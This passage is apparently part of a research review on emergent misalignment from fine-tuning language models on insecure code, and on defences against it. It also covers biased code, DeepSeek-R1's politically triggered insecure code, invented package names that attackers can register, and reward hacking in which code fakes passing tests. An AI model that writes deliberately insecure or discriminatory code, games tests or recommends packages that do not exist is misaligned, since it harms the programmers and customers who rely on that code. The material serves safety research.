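Other researchers have reproduced the effect, often at much lower rates. Tennant and colleagues repeated the GPT-4o experiment with one training run and 30 answers per question. Cundy (2025), in *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, used the same Qwen model as the original study. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, used a smaller model and asked each of the eight questions in three formats.

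| Model | Misaligned answers after insecure code | Source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 48% | Follow-up work cited in *Peer Review File* |
| GPT-4o, ten runs | 20% | Betley and colleagues |
| GPT-4o, one run | About 6% | Tennant and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 32 billion parameters | About 5% | Betley and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 32 billion parameters | About 2% | Cundy |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 4.0% (1.3% after secure code) | Kaczér and colleagues |

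The largest replication found the effect in only a minority of open models. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced it in GPT-4o and then trained 12 open models twice each on secure and on insecure code. They prompted the models with 240 unfinished sentences, including one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal. In DeepSeek-V3.1's completions, the speaker ended the friendship after the model was trained on secure code, and threatened the other person with a gun after it was trained on insecure code.

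Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, which both have more than 200 billion parameters, were significantly more misaligned in both runs after training on insecure code. Three other models were significantly more misaligned in one run. Across all the models tested, larger models tended to show a larger effect ($r=0.67$). The results for much smaller models in the table seem to conflict with this, but those rates are only a few per cent, and such a small effect is easy to miss in an average score. If 2% of answers fall from 10 to 0 on Schreiber and Goldstein's ten-point scale, the average drops by just 0.2.

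Few of these tests include recent models. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Qwen3-235B and a model released in 2026, Qwen3.5-397B. Training on insecure code lowered the alignment scores of all four. The researchers tested Qwen3.5 with its reasoning mode off, so the result may not hold when the model reasons before it answers.

### How the test changes the rate

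Betley and colleagues chose the eight main questions after seeing which ones produced interesting answers. GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers was 20% on those eight, but 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. In Cundy's replication, most of the effect came from two of the eight, one about making money quickly and one in which the user offers to grant a wish.

The format of the prompt matters too. The original Qwen model's rate of misaligned answers rose from about 5% to about 7% when the question came with a code template to fill in. Temperature, which controls how random the answers are, seems to matter less. Betley and colleagues varied it and found misalignment at every setting, with no clear pattern.

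*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) treats the judge's cut-offs of 30 and 50 as design choices that can inflate or hide differences between models. It also corrects for how often the model showed each behaviour before fine-tuning:

$$\Delta=\frac{r_{\text{after}}-r_{\text{before}}}{1-r_{\text{before}}}$$

$\Delta$ is 0.3 for a behaviour that rises from 0% to 30%, and 0.5 for one that rises from 40% to 70%, because the second rise covers 30 of the 60 percentage points left before 100%. A study that reports only the rate after fine-tuning would make the second behaviour look more than twice as bad as the first.

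Changing the judge has a similar effect. Kaczér and colleagues scored answers with the cheaper GPT-4o-mini, then rescored some with GPT-4o. The absolute rates shifted, but the ranking of the methods stayed the same. Small samples also add noise. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* uses one answer to each of 72 prompts, so a single bad answer gives a rate of 1.4%. The study therefore treats a model as dangerous only above 6%.

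### A harmful character

The leading explanation is that training on insecure code strengthens a general harmful persona. During pretraining, a model learns to imitate many kinds of people, including malicious ones. Giving more weight to a character who would write insecure code helps the model predict the insecure-code examples, but it also makes the model more likely to show that character's other habits.

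Wang and colleagues looked for such characters inside GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features that each tend to respond to a recognisable theme. They selected the features that became more active after harmful fine-tuning, then strengthened or weakened each one while the model answered questions.

Ten features had a strong effect on misalignment. The strongest, called "toxic persona", responds to quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed the misalignment in fine-tuned versions. These interventions are better evidence of causation than a correlation would be, but they don't show that the feature is the only cause of misaligned answers. The models trained on code had a different mix of active features from the models trained on bad medical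 or legal advice.

In a separate experiment, the team used reinforcement learning to reward o3-mini, a reasoning model, for writing insecure code. The model then sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona" in its written reasoning. Reinforcement learning gives the model only a score for its own answers, so it had no example answers from which to copy this persona.

This doesn't explain why training changes the model's behaviour outside coding instead of only teaching it to write insecure code. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) reports earlier findings that the broad solution is more stable than the narrow one, reaches a lower loss and has more influence on how the model predicts pretraining text. Kaczér and colleagues add, from the same line of work, that the broad solution requires a smaller change to the weights.

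Cundy tested a related idea, that LoRA causes the misalignment because its matrices are too small to learn a new skill. If so, a very small adapter would learn almost nothing and a very large one could learn the narrow skill, so misalignment should peak in between. He trained the Qwen model at 18 ranks from 2 to 512, three times each, and average misalignment peaked at around rank 50.

Cundy acknowledges that the support for his idea is weak. The overall misalignment rate was only about 2%, the pattern differed between questions, and some misalignment remained at the highest ranks. Models with larger adapters also gave answers that looked more like code, which the judge tends to score as incoherent and therefore exclude. The GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 results are also evidence against LoRA being the main cause, since OpenAI's fine-tuning service changes all the weights, according to *Persona-Model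 Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*.

### Malicious or merely careless?

People write most insecure code by mistake. The training examples could equally well come from a careless programmer who means no harm, so it isn't obvious why training on them should give a model a malicious character.

The composition of the dataset may explain why the model takes on a malicious character rather than a careless one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careless character is at first ten times as likely as a malicious one, and that the careless one leaves a vulnerability in 60% of programs and the malicious one in 95%. Each insecure example then multiplies the odds of malicious over careless by $0.95/0.60\approx1.58$. Ten insecure examples multiply the odds by about 99, which makes the malicious character about ten times as likely as the careless one. A single secure example multiplies the odds of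 careless over malicious by $0.40/0.05=8$, enough to cancel four or five insecure ones. Training doesn't literally compare characters, but 6,000 flawed programs without one exception look deliberate.

Wang and colleagues' results from mixing secure and insecure code are consistent with this. GPT-4o became mildly misaligned when 75% of the examples were insecure, compared with 25% for bad health advice. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own code, with the usual few mistakes, is therefore unlikely to see the effect in standard tests, although the toxic-persona feature was already more active when only 5% of the examples were bad.

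Other results suggest that training data needn't be blatantly malicious to cause misalignment. In the same study, subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice, even though a subtle error looks more like an honest one. Part of that gap may come from the scoring, which treats absurd answers as incoherent. *Position* (2026) reports misaligned answers even after fine-tuning on harmless material, at rates of 5.88% for a set of aesthetic preferences and 4.52% for a set of scatological ones. These are close to the 4.01% that Kaczér and colleagues measured for insecure code, so some of the misalignment at low rates may come from training on something unusual, whatever its intent.

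A direct test would be to train one model on real programmers' mistakes and another on deliberate flaws of the same types. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) cites the broader objection that training only on narrow data poorly represents how developers train models.

### When toxic comments make code less secure

Training on text that contains no code can also make a model's programs less secure. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-Coder 32B on online comments from a public collection with toxicity ratings, using toxic comments for some versions and an equal amount of benign ones for others. Each version then wrote solutions to the HumanEval problems five times, and the static analysers Bandit and Pylint counted the weaknesses in the code.

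The number of weaknesses in the code rose by 34% after training on toxic comments and by 16% after training on benign ones, while the programs worked as well as before or better. So nearly half of the increase after toxic comments came from training on comments of any kind. The models trained on toxic comments produced about 16% more weaknesses than those trained on benign ones (134 versus 116 for every 100 in the original model's code).

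Llama was affected more than Qwen, with an average increase of 27.3% compared with 9.5%. Wu and colleagues suggest that Qwen's specialised training on code protected it. After eight passes through the data, Qwen's increase reached 24.2%, so the protection seems to weaken with more training.

I would treat the size of the effect with caution. HumanEval's problems rarely involve databases, web pages or passwords, so they offer few chances to write code with a serious security weakness. Pylint mainly checks code quality, and although the researchers switched off several warnings unrelated to security, some of the rest are only loosely related to it. The comparison between toxic and benign comments is more reliable than the counts.

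Showing a model vulnerable code in its prompt seems to have much less effect than training on it. Wu and colleagues put either vulnerable functions or their repaired versions in the prompts of six models. The new code had 1.0% to 5.5% more weaknesses when the prompt contained the vulnerable versions, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Giving the model a reason during training

The classroom control suggested a remedy called inoculation prompting, which puts an explanation for the bad behaviour in the training prompt and leaves it out when people use the model. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) trained a model on insecure code with an instruction saying it was a malicious, evil assistant. Insecure code is already a likely answer to that instruction, so training puts less pressure on the model to change how it behaves when the instruction is absent.

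The method requires very few resources. Schreiber and Goldstein write that it reduced misaligned answers from about 20% to about 3% in GPT-4.1-mini. In Kaczér and colleagues' tests, it worked well on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model but only lowered the rate from 4.01% to 1.92% on the 7-billion-parameter one.

Prompts can easily bring the misalignment back. Models inoculated in this way gave misaligned answers again when told that they were evil. More worryingly for a code model, they also did so to some degree when told that they write insecure code, or even *secure* code. Dubiński and colleagues found that instructions meaning the opposite of the training instruction could set off the behaviour if they resembled it. The problem was smaller when the training answers came from the model itself or included its reasoning.

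The wording of the instruction also matters. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) found that such instructions often failed to make the original model misbehave, perhaps because it refused, and earlier work had linked this failure to weaker protection. An instruction to play a villainous adviser worked better than a plain statement that the model was evil. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a test on other kinds of bad behaviour in which inoculation made two of six models more willing to carry out explicit requests for the behaviour it was meant to prevent.

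### Adding harmless examples

A fully insecure dataset has the strongest effect, so a developer could weaken it by diluting the dataset or by training on good examples afterwards. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a misaligned GPT-4o on about 120 examples of secure code, after which only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. When they used the same amount of correct health advice instead, 0.5% were misaligned. But the model retrained on health advice still wrote more insecure code than the one retrained on secure code, so retraining can remove most misaligned answers without fully removing the insecure coding.

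Dubiński and colleagues then showed that testing with ordinary questions fails to detect much of the remaining misaligned behaviour. They trained models on a mix of insecure code and helpful answers to everyday requests, then tested them with and without an instruction to write each answer as a Python string.

| Share of insecure code | GPT-4o, with the coding instruction | GPT-4.1, with the coding instruction |
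|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| 90% | 25.0% | 43.3% |

Without the instruction, the rate never rose above 0.4% for GPT-4o or 2.1% for GPT-4.1 in any training mixture with up to 90% insecure code. With the instruction, some misalignment appeared even when 5% of the training examples were insecure. Training on 10,000 helpful examples after the insecure ones did not remove the misalignment.

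The result resembles an unintended backdoor. The helpful examples contain no code, so they shape how the model behaves in conversation, while its behaviour on prompts that look like programming still comes mainly from the insecure examples. Dubiński and colleagues found the same split when they trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for poisonous fish dishes and the rest for harmless dishes without fish. The model gave misaligned answers to 8.7% of prompts about being bored on a fishing trip and to none about being bored on a road trip.

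Programmers often give a model code along with their questions. If the small lender's programmer asks for advice inside a code editor, the surrounding files might have the same effect as the coding instruction. The researchers used a format close to the training data, though, and a weaker cue may have less effect. Developers checking a code model for emergent misalignment should at least ask the questions both in a coding format and in plain conversation.

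### Restricting what training can change

Kaczér and colleagues compared methods that a fine-tuning service could apply to every customer's data. One adds a penalty for drifting away from the original model:

$$L=L_{\text{data}}+\lambda\,D_{\text{KL}}(\theta,\theta_0)$$

Here $\theta$ is the model in training, $\theta_0$ is the original, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far apart their predictions are on the customer's examples. SAFEHOLD's anchoring term is similar but compares the models on eight harmful requests. LDIFS, another method, penalises changes in the model's internal activity.

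Persona vectors work more like inoculation. The provider measures how the model's internal activity differs between answers written under an "evil" instruction and answers written under a helpful one. It adds this difference to the model's activity throughout training and removes it afterwards. Because the addition already shifts the model towards the harmful character, training puts less pressure on the weights to change in that direction.

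The remaining methods add harmless examples amounting to 5% of the customer's data. Plain interleaving picks them at random. Interleaving++ scores each candidate by how much worse a misaligned model predicts the answer than an aligned one does:

$$s=\frac{L_{\text{misaligned}}-L_{\text{aligned}}}{L_{\text{aligned}}+\varepsilon}$$

The small constant $\varepsilon$ keeps answers that are very easy to predict from getting extreme scores. If we ignore $\varepsilon$, an answer with losses of 1.2 and 0.8 scores 0.5, while one with losses of 0.88 and 0.8 scores 0.1 and would probably not be chosen. The method also drops refusals, because too many of them made the model's ordinary answers less coherent.

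The table gives the results for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model after training on insecure code.

| Method | Misaligned answers to general questions | Incoherent answers to general questions | Misaligned answers to coding requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.01% | 18.99% | 51.60% |
| Penalty for drifting | 0.38% | 0.62% | 25.69% |
| LDIFS | 3.64% | 20.03% | 52.98% |
| Persona vectors | 0.08% | 3.42% | 51.28% |
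| Inoculation prompting | 1.92% | 22.41% | 53.17% |
| Interleaving | 0.58% | 14.58% | 51.69% |
| Interleaving++ | 0.30% | 13.06% | 52.80% |

Kaczér and colleagues count a high figure in the last column as a success, because a good method should let customers teach the model what they want. For anyone who depends on the code, though, all but one of these methods leave insecure programs as common as they are without them. The drift penalty roughly halves the rate, but it is still far above the original model's 2.96%.

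Persona vectors reduced general misalignment by an average of 96.6%, and Interleaving++ by 94.3%, across this dataset and three sets of bad legal, medical and security advice. Each score comes from a single training run, so the gap between them could be due to chance.

The methods differ more in how much they hinder customers who fine-tune for legitimate purposes. Kaczér and colleagues invented an arithmetic task in which the usual symbols swap meanings. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model scored between 30% and 38% on the three altered versions, but with the drift penalty it scored 1% or less. The penalty did no harm on questions in Faroese, a more realistic test of learning something new. Persona vectors failed badly in reinforcement learning on school mathematics. Ordinary training raised a smaller model's score from 66.33% to 90.66%, but with persona vectors it ended at 66.00% or, at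 a higher strength, 38.33%. Interleaving did not impair the model's learning on either task.

These methods need little extra computing. Persona vectors take less than an hour to prepare on one graphics card, and Interleaving++ requires scoring the candidate examples once and 5% more training. Kaczér and colleagues recommend Interleaving++ overall. Since it also mixes in harmless data, a provider would need to test it with coding cues before relying on it.

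Schreiber and Goldstein propose training for less time. In their experiments, models learned to write insecure code before they became misaligned outside coding. On average, the models had learned 93% of the task by the last checkpoint without significant misalignment. For GPT-4o, where they couldn't save checkpoints, cutting the learning rate to 3% of its usual value removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of task performance.

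The task in those figures is writing insecure code, so the early-stopped models still write it. A checkpoint without a statistically significant effect may have a small one that the test missed. On prompts designed to bring out bad behaviour, the early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 behaved about as well as the version trained on secure code, but the early-stopped Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained one.

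## Biased code and fake code

Models write prejudiced rules, invent packages and fake test results without being trained to, and most of the evidence on biased and fake code comes from models as their developers released them. Researchers have studied fine-tuning mainly as a remedy, except in the case of code that fakes success, where they have also trained models to write it and looked for side effects.

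### How a prejudice becomes a line of code

Suppose the small lender's programmer asks for a function that decides who may have a loan, and the application form includes marital status. A model could write this:

```python
def eligible(applicant):
    score = applicant.income / 1000 - 10 * applicant.missed_payments
    if applicant.marital_status == "divorced":
        score -= 5
    return score >= 30
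```

A model can write a prejudice into a scoring function, for example one that scores applicants on income and repayment record and then takes five points off if they are divorced. It can also write a prejudice as an explicit condition. *Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code* (Rabbi, Ling and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function for choosing journalists that accepts anyone with a journalism degree unless they are transgender.

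The usual test runs the program on people who are identical except for one attribute. If $a$ and $a'$ are two values of that attribute and $x$ is everything else about the person, the program $f$ is biased when, for some $x$,

$$f(x,a)\neq f(x,a')$$

Tests can miss bias in code if they cover too narrow a range of cases. For example, a lending program may score an applicant who earns 32,000 and has never missed a payment at 32 if married and 27 if divorced, and accept only the married applicant. At an income of 60,000 it accepts both, so a tester who tried only well-paid applicants would miss the bias. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Reasoning Shapes Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code?*, avoid this problem by scanning the program text, without running it, for rules that change a score according to a sensitive attribute.

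Both methods miss a program that rejects everyone from certain postcodes, even if nearly everyone there belongs to one ethnic group. *FairCoder* (2025) similarly objects that tests that change one attribute at a time can overlook unequal outcomes between whole groups, and adds that these tests fail when the model refuses to write the program.

Someone also has to decide which personal attributes a task justifies using. For example, it is reasonable to check age before issuing a licence, but not to turn down a journalist because of it. Rabbi and colleagues therefore list the relevant attributes for each kind of task and count the use of any other personal attribute as a fault.

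### The measurements of 2023

The first measurements of biased code used prompts that came close to requesting prejudice. In *Uncovering and Quantifying Social Biases in Code Generation*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023) showed models two finished functions, one for picking out cars and one for picking out apples, followed by the opening line of a third. That line might, for example, name a function for finding "disgusting people" and list ethnicity among its inputs. They had the models complete each of 392 such prompts ten times and used a trained classifier to check the results for bias.

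It found bias in 9.36% of the completions from the smallest CodeGen model and 82.64% of those from Codex, the model behind GitHub's Copilot assistant at the time. Larger models in the same family had higher rates. This may partly reflect ability, since a weak model often fails to write any meaningful condition, biased or not.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Testing and Mitigation in LLM-based Code Generation*, called those prompts unrealistic. They used 334 plain requests, such as one for a function to assess whether someone is employable, and listed attributes the model could use. GPT-4 wrote biased code for 59.88% of them. Asking it to avoid bias lowered the rate to 36.23%. When the researchers ran their tests on the code and gave GPT-4 the results to work from, the rate fell to 10.48%, and to 4.79% with the best wording.

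These models are long out of use, and the rates were high partly because of the study's design. Huang and colleagues counted education as a protected attribute, so a function that preferred better-educated job applicants was biased by their definition. Their prompts also suggested race and gender as attributes the model might use. Later studies do much the same, so their rates can't show how often a model brings in an attribute such as religion when the prompt doesn't mention it.

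### Does it help to ask for fairness?

Rabbi and colleagues asked four models to write programs for 343 tasks, such as deciding who gets a social benefit, a university place or a licence. They then repeated the test twice, once telling the model to think step by step and ensure fairness, and once also telling it that it was a fair and impartial developer. The table gives the share of working programs that were biased.

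| Model | No instruction | Step by step | Step by step, as a fair developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 60.58% | 72.65% | 68.66% |
| Google's codechat-bison | 40.06% | 55.51% | 49.10% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 36.33% | 36.65% | 48.78% |
| CodeLlama, 70 billion parameters | 28.34% | 25.72% | 25.13% |

The instructions made the code more biased in most cases. Rabbi and colleagues think that writing out its reasoning brings out the stereotypes a model has learned. The step-by-step results for Claude 3 Haiku may be a copying error, though, because they match, on all eight bias measures, a set of results that the paper reports elsewhere for prompts without instructions.

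CodeLlama's low rate also depends on temperature. At a low temperature of 0.2, its rate rose to 65.19%, while Codechat-bison's fell to 19.36%. A developer who compares two models at a single temperature could easily pick the worse one.

The four models date from 2023 and 2024. Sun and colleagues tested nine open models, several of them newer, on code for job hiring, college admission and medical treatment. On average, 64% of the programs were biased when the models wrote code straight away and 40% when they reasoned first. The improvement seems to contradict Rabbi and colleagues' findings, but much of it may not be real.

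The three models whose bias fell most also wrote much worse code when they reasoned. Llama 2's bias rate dropped from 80% to 18%, while its Pylint code-quality score dropped from 0.80 to 0.27. Sun and colleagues count a program as unbiased if they find no rule in it that treats groups differently, so even a broken or empty program counts as unbiased. For the five models whose code quality held up, the average bias rate fell only from 61% to 56%. The rate rose slightly for one of these, Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters.

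More detailed prompts worked better. Sun and colleagues tested two from Huang and colleagues on five models, and the prompts cut the average bias rate from 56% to about 20%. However, the prompt with worked examples also lowered the average quality score from 0.77 to 0.55. Asking for fairness therefore sometimes works, but the result depends on the model and the wording, and a developer has to check that the program still does its job.

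### Catching the prejudice before the code

Bias often appears in a model's written reasoning before it appears in the code. GPT-5.1, used as a judge, found bias in 74.3% of the reasoning on the medical tasks. But the code can be biased even when the reasoning is fair. One model's reasoning included a reminder to be careful about bias, and the model then wrote a rule that gave male applicants an extra point.

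Sun and colleagues built a method called ProbeDebias that checks the reasoning and, if necessary, rewrites it before the model writes any code. The check adds a fixed sentence to the end of the reasoning, saying that the reasoning is biased, and measures how surprising the model finds that sentence. If $\ell$ is the average loss on the sentence's tokens, the bias score is

$$s=\frac{2}{1+e^{\beta\ell}}$$

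where $\beta$ sets how sharply the score falls as the loss grows. With $\beta=1$, a loss of 0.2 gives a score of 0.90 and a loss of 3 gives 0.09. The researchers trained a LoRA adapter so that the sentence is easy to predict after biased reasoning and hard to predict after fair reasoning. The adapter affects only the check, and the model writes its code without it.

The check classified the reasoning with 86.18% accuracy, measured by agreement with GPT-5.1, which agreed with human reviewers on about 82% of a sample. When the check finds bias, a larger model, Qwen3-Max, rewrites the reasoning, and the original model writes code from the new version. This reduced the average bias rate from 56% to 9% with almost no loss of quality.

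The method worked much less well on unfamiliar tasks. On 32 tasks from another collection, which involved attributes such as religion and marital status, the bias rate fell only from 60.0% to 54.4%. The improvement seems to depend a good deal on the particular tasks used in training.

Rabbi and colleagues took a simpler approach. Before any code is written, one agent reads the task and lists which of the available attributes the task needs. The program must not use any others. Other agents then check the code against this list and repair it. With GPT-3.5, this cut bias by 65.1%, and a measure of whether programs use the right attributes rose from 75.80% to 83.97%. In a separate team of agents, telling every agent to be fair gave worse results than telling none, perhaps because each relied on the others to ensure fairness.

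### Has anyone trained a model to discriminate?

Liu, Huang, Rabbi, Sun and their colleagues did not fine-tune the code-writing models to add or remove bias, so the bias rates they report describe models after ordinary training. The scaling study by Bowen and colleagues included politically biased training data, but that data was text, and they did not test its effect on the code the models write.

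Fine-tuning could plausibly make the bias worse. If the lender fine-tuned a model on ten years of its own programs, and most of the older ones deducted points for divorce, the model would learn to deduct them too. Tests and static analysers for security would not detect the bias, because the programs would work and have no security holes. An experiment could train one copy of a model on programs with such rules and another on the same programs without them, to measure how many examples it takes to teach the bias and whether prejudice about divorce spreads to religion or race.

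### Favouring one company's services

A program can also be biased toward particular products. If the lender wants a program that transcribes recorded phone calls, the model has to pick a speech recognition service, and the programmer may never consider another. *The Invisible Hand* (2025) examined 20,026 answers that seven models gave to requests like this. For speech recognition, more than 78.70% of the programs used Google's services.

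The study measured concentration with the Gini index, which is 0 when all providers get an equal share and approaches 1 when a single provider gets everything. The index averaged 0.91 for speech recognition and was lower for other tasks. Models sometimes differed in which service they used.

A high index doesn't prove that the choice was unjustified. A popular service appears in more public code, so a model trained to predict that code will suggest it more often, and many programmers would have chosen it anyway. The bias is more likely to harm smaller competitors, and customers for whom another service would have been cheaper or better. The bias could also grow if programmers publish the suggested code and developers train the next model on it.

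No one is known to have tried to create these preferences, but Zhang's experiments with reinforcement learning suggest that someone could. In those experiments, answers from an attacker's tool during training gave models a lasting preference for a brand. Zhang did not test whether such a preference affects which services a model builds into its programs.

### When security depends on who is named

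In November 2025, the security company CrowdStrike reported another kind of unequal treatment in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers*. Its researchers tested DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek had released that January. They ran the open weights themselves so that filters in DeepSeek's app could not affect the results.

CrowdStrike gave the model 50 coding tasks and varied one line of its instructions, which said who the code was for. The 121 versions of this line, such as one for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan, were all irrelevant to the task. The share of vulnerable programs rose from 19% with no such detail to 27.2% when the line mentioned an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but these figures give an increase of 43%, or 8.2 percentage points.

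The model wrote 250 programs for each version of the line, five per task, so the result for Tibet amounts to 68 vulnerable programs, compared with about 48 without the line. Among 121 versions, some would have rates well above the baseline by chance, and CrowdStrike doesn't say whether its significance tests allow for this. The pattern is more persuasive than any single figure, because mentions of Tibet, the Uyghurs and the Falun Gong religious movement, all sensitive subjects for the Chinese government, led to significantly less secure code.

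A language model judged the code, and its verdicts on whether code was vulnerable matched a human reviewer's for 91% of 85 programs. The 9% error rate is larger than the effect of mentioning Tibet, but this is tolerable if the judge errs equally often with and without the political detail. A static analyser run without the names would have been a useful second check.

DeepSeek-R1 also refused 45% of the requests that mentioned Falun Gong. It often planned the whole program in its reasoning and then declined to write it. Western models almost always wrote the code.

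Nobody has established why the model behaves this way. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained it to write insecure code for particular groups. Chinese law requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and training for this purpose may have taught the model to associate certain names with something bad. CrowdStrike suggests that the result could be a form of emergent misalignment, the effect that Betley and colleagues produced by training on insecure code. But CrowdStrike could observe only the finished model, without the known training data and control models that Betley and colleagues had.

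There might be a simpler explanation. An unusual political detail might interfere with how the model processes the rest of the prompt, or the model might associate it with the kind of website that amateurs tend to write. In a follow-up test with a longer prompt, CrowdStrike compared a website for Uyghurs with one for a football fan club, and found less serious flaws in the fan club's. Testing the main explanation would require fine-tuning two copies of a model from before its political training, one with that training and one without.

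The behaviour resembles a backdoor, since a cue in the prompt makes the code less secure, but there is no evidence that anyone planted it. The programmer gets less secure code either way. CrowdStrike advises companies to test a coding assistant in the setting where they will use it, because general benchmarks would not include the names that trigger the behaviour.

### Packages that do not exist

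A Python program usually relies on packages, which are collections of ready-made code that anyone can download from a public registry called PyPI. JavaScript has a similar registry called npm. Models sometimes generate instructions to install packages that aren't in these registries.

At first, an invented package name only stops the program from working. But anyone can publish a package, so an attacker can ask the same model the same questions, note which names it invents, and register one with harmful code inside. The next programmer who follows the model's advice downloads that package, and installing it can be enough to run the attacker's code. *PackMonitor* (2026) points out that attackers no longer have to guess which names people will type, since they can collect the names that popular models invent most often.

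The attacker in this case doesn't touch the model or its training data. Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) state this assumption in *We Have a Package for You!*, which measures invented package names in 16 models. They cite an earlier test in which someone published a package under an invented name, and other people downloaded it and built it into their own projects.

The 16 models, all now old, produced 576,000 code samples and named 2.23 million packages, of which 19.7% did not exist. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate of invented packages, at 3.59%, followed by GPT-4 at 4.05% and GPT-3.5 at 5.76%. The open models averaged 21.7%, and the lowest rate among them was 13.63%, from a small DeepSeek model.

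An attacker needs a model to invent the same package name repeatedly. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had led to an invented package and ran each one ten more times. The same name came back every time for 43% of the prompts and never for 39%. Only 13.4% of the invented names were within two characters of a real Python package, so most weren't misspellings, and the older defence of watching for near-copies of popular names would miss them. Some names came from confusion between languages, as 8.7% of the invented Python packages exist in JavaScript.

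Four out of five fake package names were each invented by only one of the models tested, which limits how many programmers a single fake package can reach. Current models may differ in this respect, and even one widely used model has enough users to be worth attacking.

Open models still invented packages in recent tests. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that 24.7% of the Python packages that eight models named did not exist. Counting modules that come with Python as inventions would have raised the rate to 32.3%, so figures from studies that treat these modules differently aren't comparable. One model with 1.5 billion parameters invented nearly half of the packages it named, but results for such small models are weak evidence about the models most programmers now use.

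### Fewer inventions, worse programs

Spracklen and colleagues tried three remedies on two of the open models. They looked up relevant real packages and added them to the prompt (retrieval). They asked the model whether each package it had named was real, and made it try again if it answered no. They also fine-tuned the models on 560,000 earlier answers from which they had removed every invented name. The table gives the share of packages that the models invented.

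| Remedy | DeepSeek Coder, 6.7 billion parameters | CodeLlama, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.14% | 26.28% |
| Retrieval | 12.24% | 13.40% |
| Self-checking | 13.04% | 25.51% |
| Fine-tuning | 2.66% | 10.27% |
| All three | 2.40% | 9.32% |

Fine-tuning worked best by far, but it roughly halved DeepSeek Coder's pass@1 on HumanEval, a test of programming ability, from 51.4% to 25.3%. CodeLlama's score fell from 19.6% to 16.4%. Spracklen and colleagues note that the lower scores are still comparable to those of some other models of the time, but the drop would still matter to someone who had chosen DeepSeek Coder for its programming.

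The training examples may explain the loss of coding skill. Each one paired a request or a program with a list of the packages it needed, so the models got no practice in writing code. Mixing in ordinary programming examples might have preserved more of the skill, but the researchers didn't test this.

Self-checking barely helped CodeLlama because the model called almost every package real. The other three models tested on this, including DeepSeek Coder, recognised package names they had invented more than 75% of the time. A model can therefore often tell that a name is wrong after writing it.

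Unlike fine-tuning, retrieval doesn't change the model's weights, so it can't do lasting damage to the model's ability to program. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, retrieval cut the rate of invented Python packages from 24.7% to 11.5%. Always choosing the most likely next token lowered it to 19.3%, while one of the more elaborate methods of choosing tokens raised it to 32.3%.

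*PackMonitor* checks package names against a list of approved packages while the model is still writing, aiming to let no invented name through. This prevents broken programs, but it stops the attack only if the list excludes the attacker's package. If the list covers the whole registry, an invented name passes once the attacker has registered it. A list limited to established packages would be safer, but someone would have to maintain it, and it would also block good new packages.

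None of these experiments trained a model to invent more packages or to recommend a particular fake one. The backdoor studies give good reason to think this is possible, since a package name is much shorter than a vulnerability for a model to learn.

### Code that fakes a passing test

Suppose the lender wants a function that calculates monthly repayments, and supplies three loans with the correct answers as a test. Fake code checks for those three loans and returns stored answers instead of doing the calculation, so it passes the test but gives real customers the wrong figure.

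Reinforcement learning can teach this by accident. In reward hacking, a model earns the reward without doing what the developer wanted, as Qwen's agents did when they fetched official bug fixes.

Training on insecure code can change a model's behaviour outside programming, and researchers have asked whether training on code that fakes success does too. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of GPT-4o on recorded examples of reward hacking in coding tasks and compared it with another trained on honest work. Neither copy gave any misaligned answers in their main test, but the toxic-persona feature was noticeably more active in the copy trained on hacks. They describe this as suggestive evidence that the feature can give early warning of misalignment. They also ran three tests of deception and concluded that reward hacking does cause some misaligned behaviour.

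Stronger evidence comes from models that were rewarded for cheating. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) describes a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, which used coding tasks from the company's actual model training. MacDiarmid's team first told the models about particular hacks, through synthetic documents or prompts. Models that then learned to cheat on the tasks also misbehaved in unrelated situations.

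The two results are compatible. Wang and colleagues' model learned to imitate recorded hacks, whereas reinforcement learning rewarded Anthropic's models for using hacks in their own answers. The studies also used different models and different tests of misalignment, so it isn't clear which difference matters. A fair comparison would require training copies of the same model each way on the same hacks.

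Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce the effect outside Anthropic's training system and, as their title indicates, partly succeeded. They have published their code and some of the trained models. They also tried inoculation prompting, but agreed with a reader that the low rates of misalignment and wide error bars make it hard to say whether it helped.

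## Screening training data and tracing bad output back to it

Screening the training data is the earliest defence against poisoning, because a model can't learn from examples that have been removed. Developers usually run the fastest filters first, which leaves less code for the slower ones. Every filter also rejects some clean code. Because poisoned files are rare, even a small false-positive rate can mean that most of the rejected files are clean.

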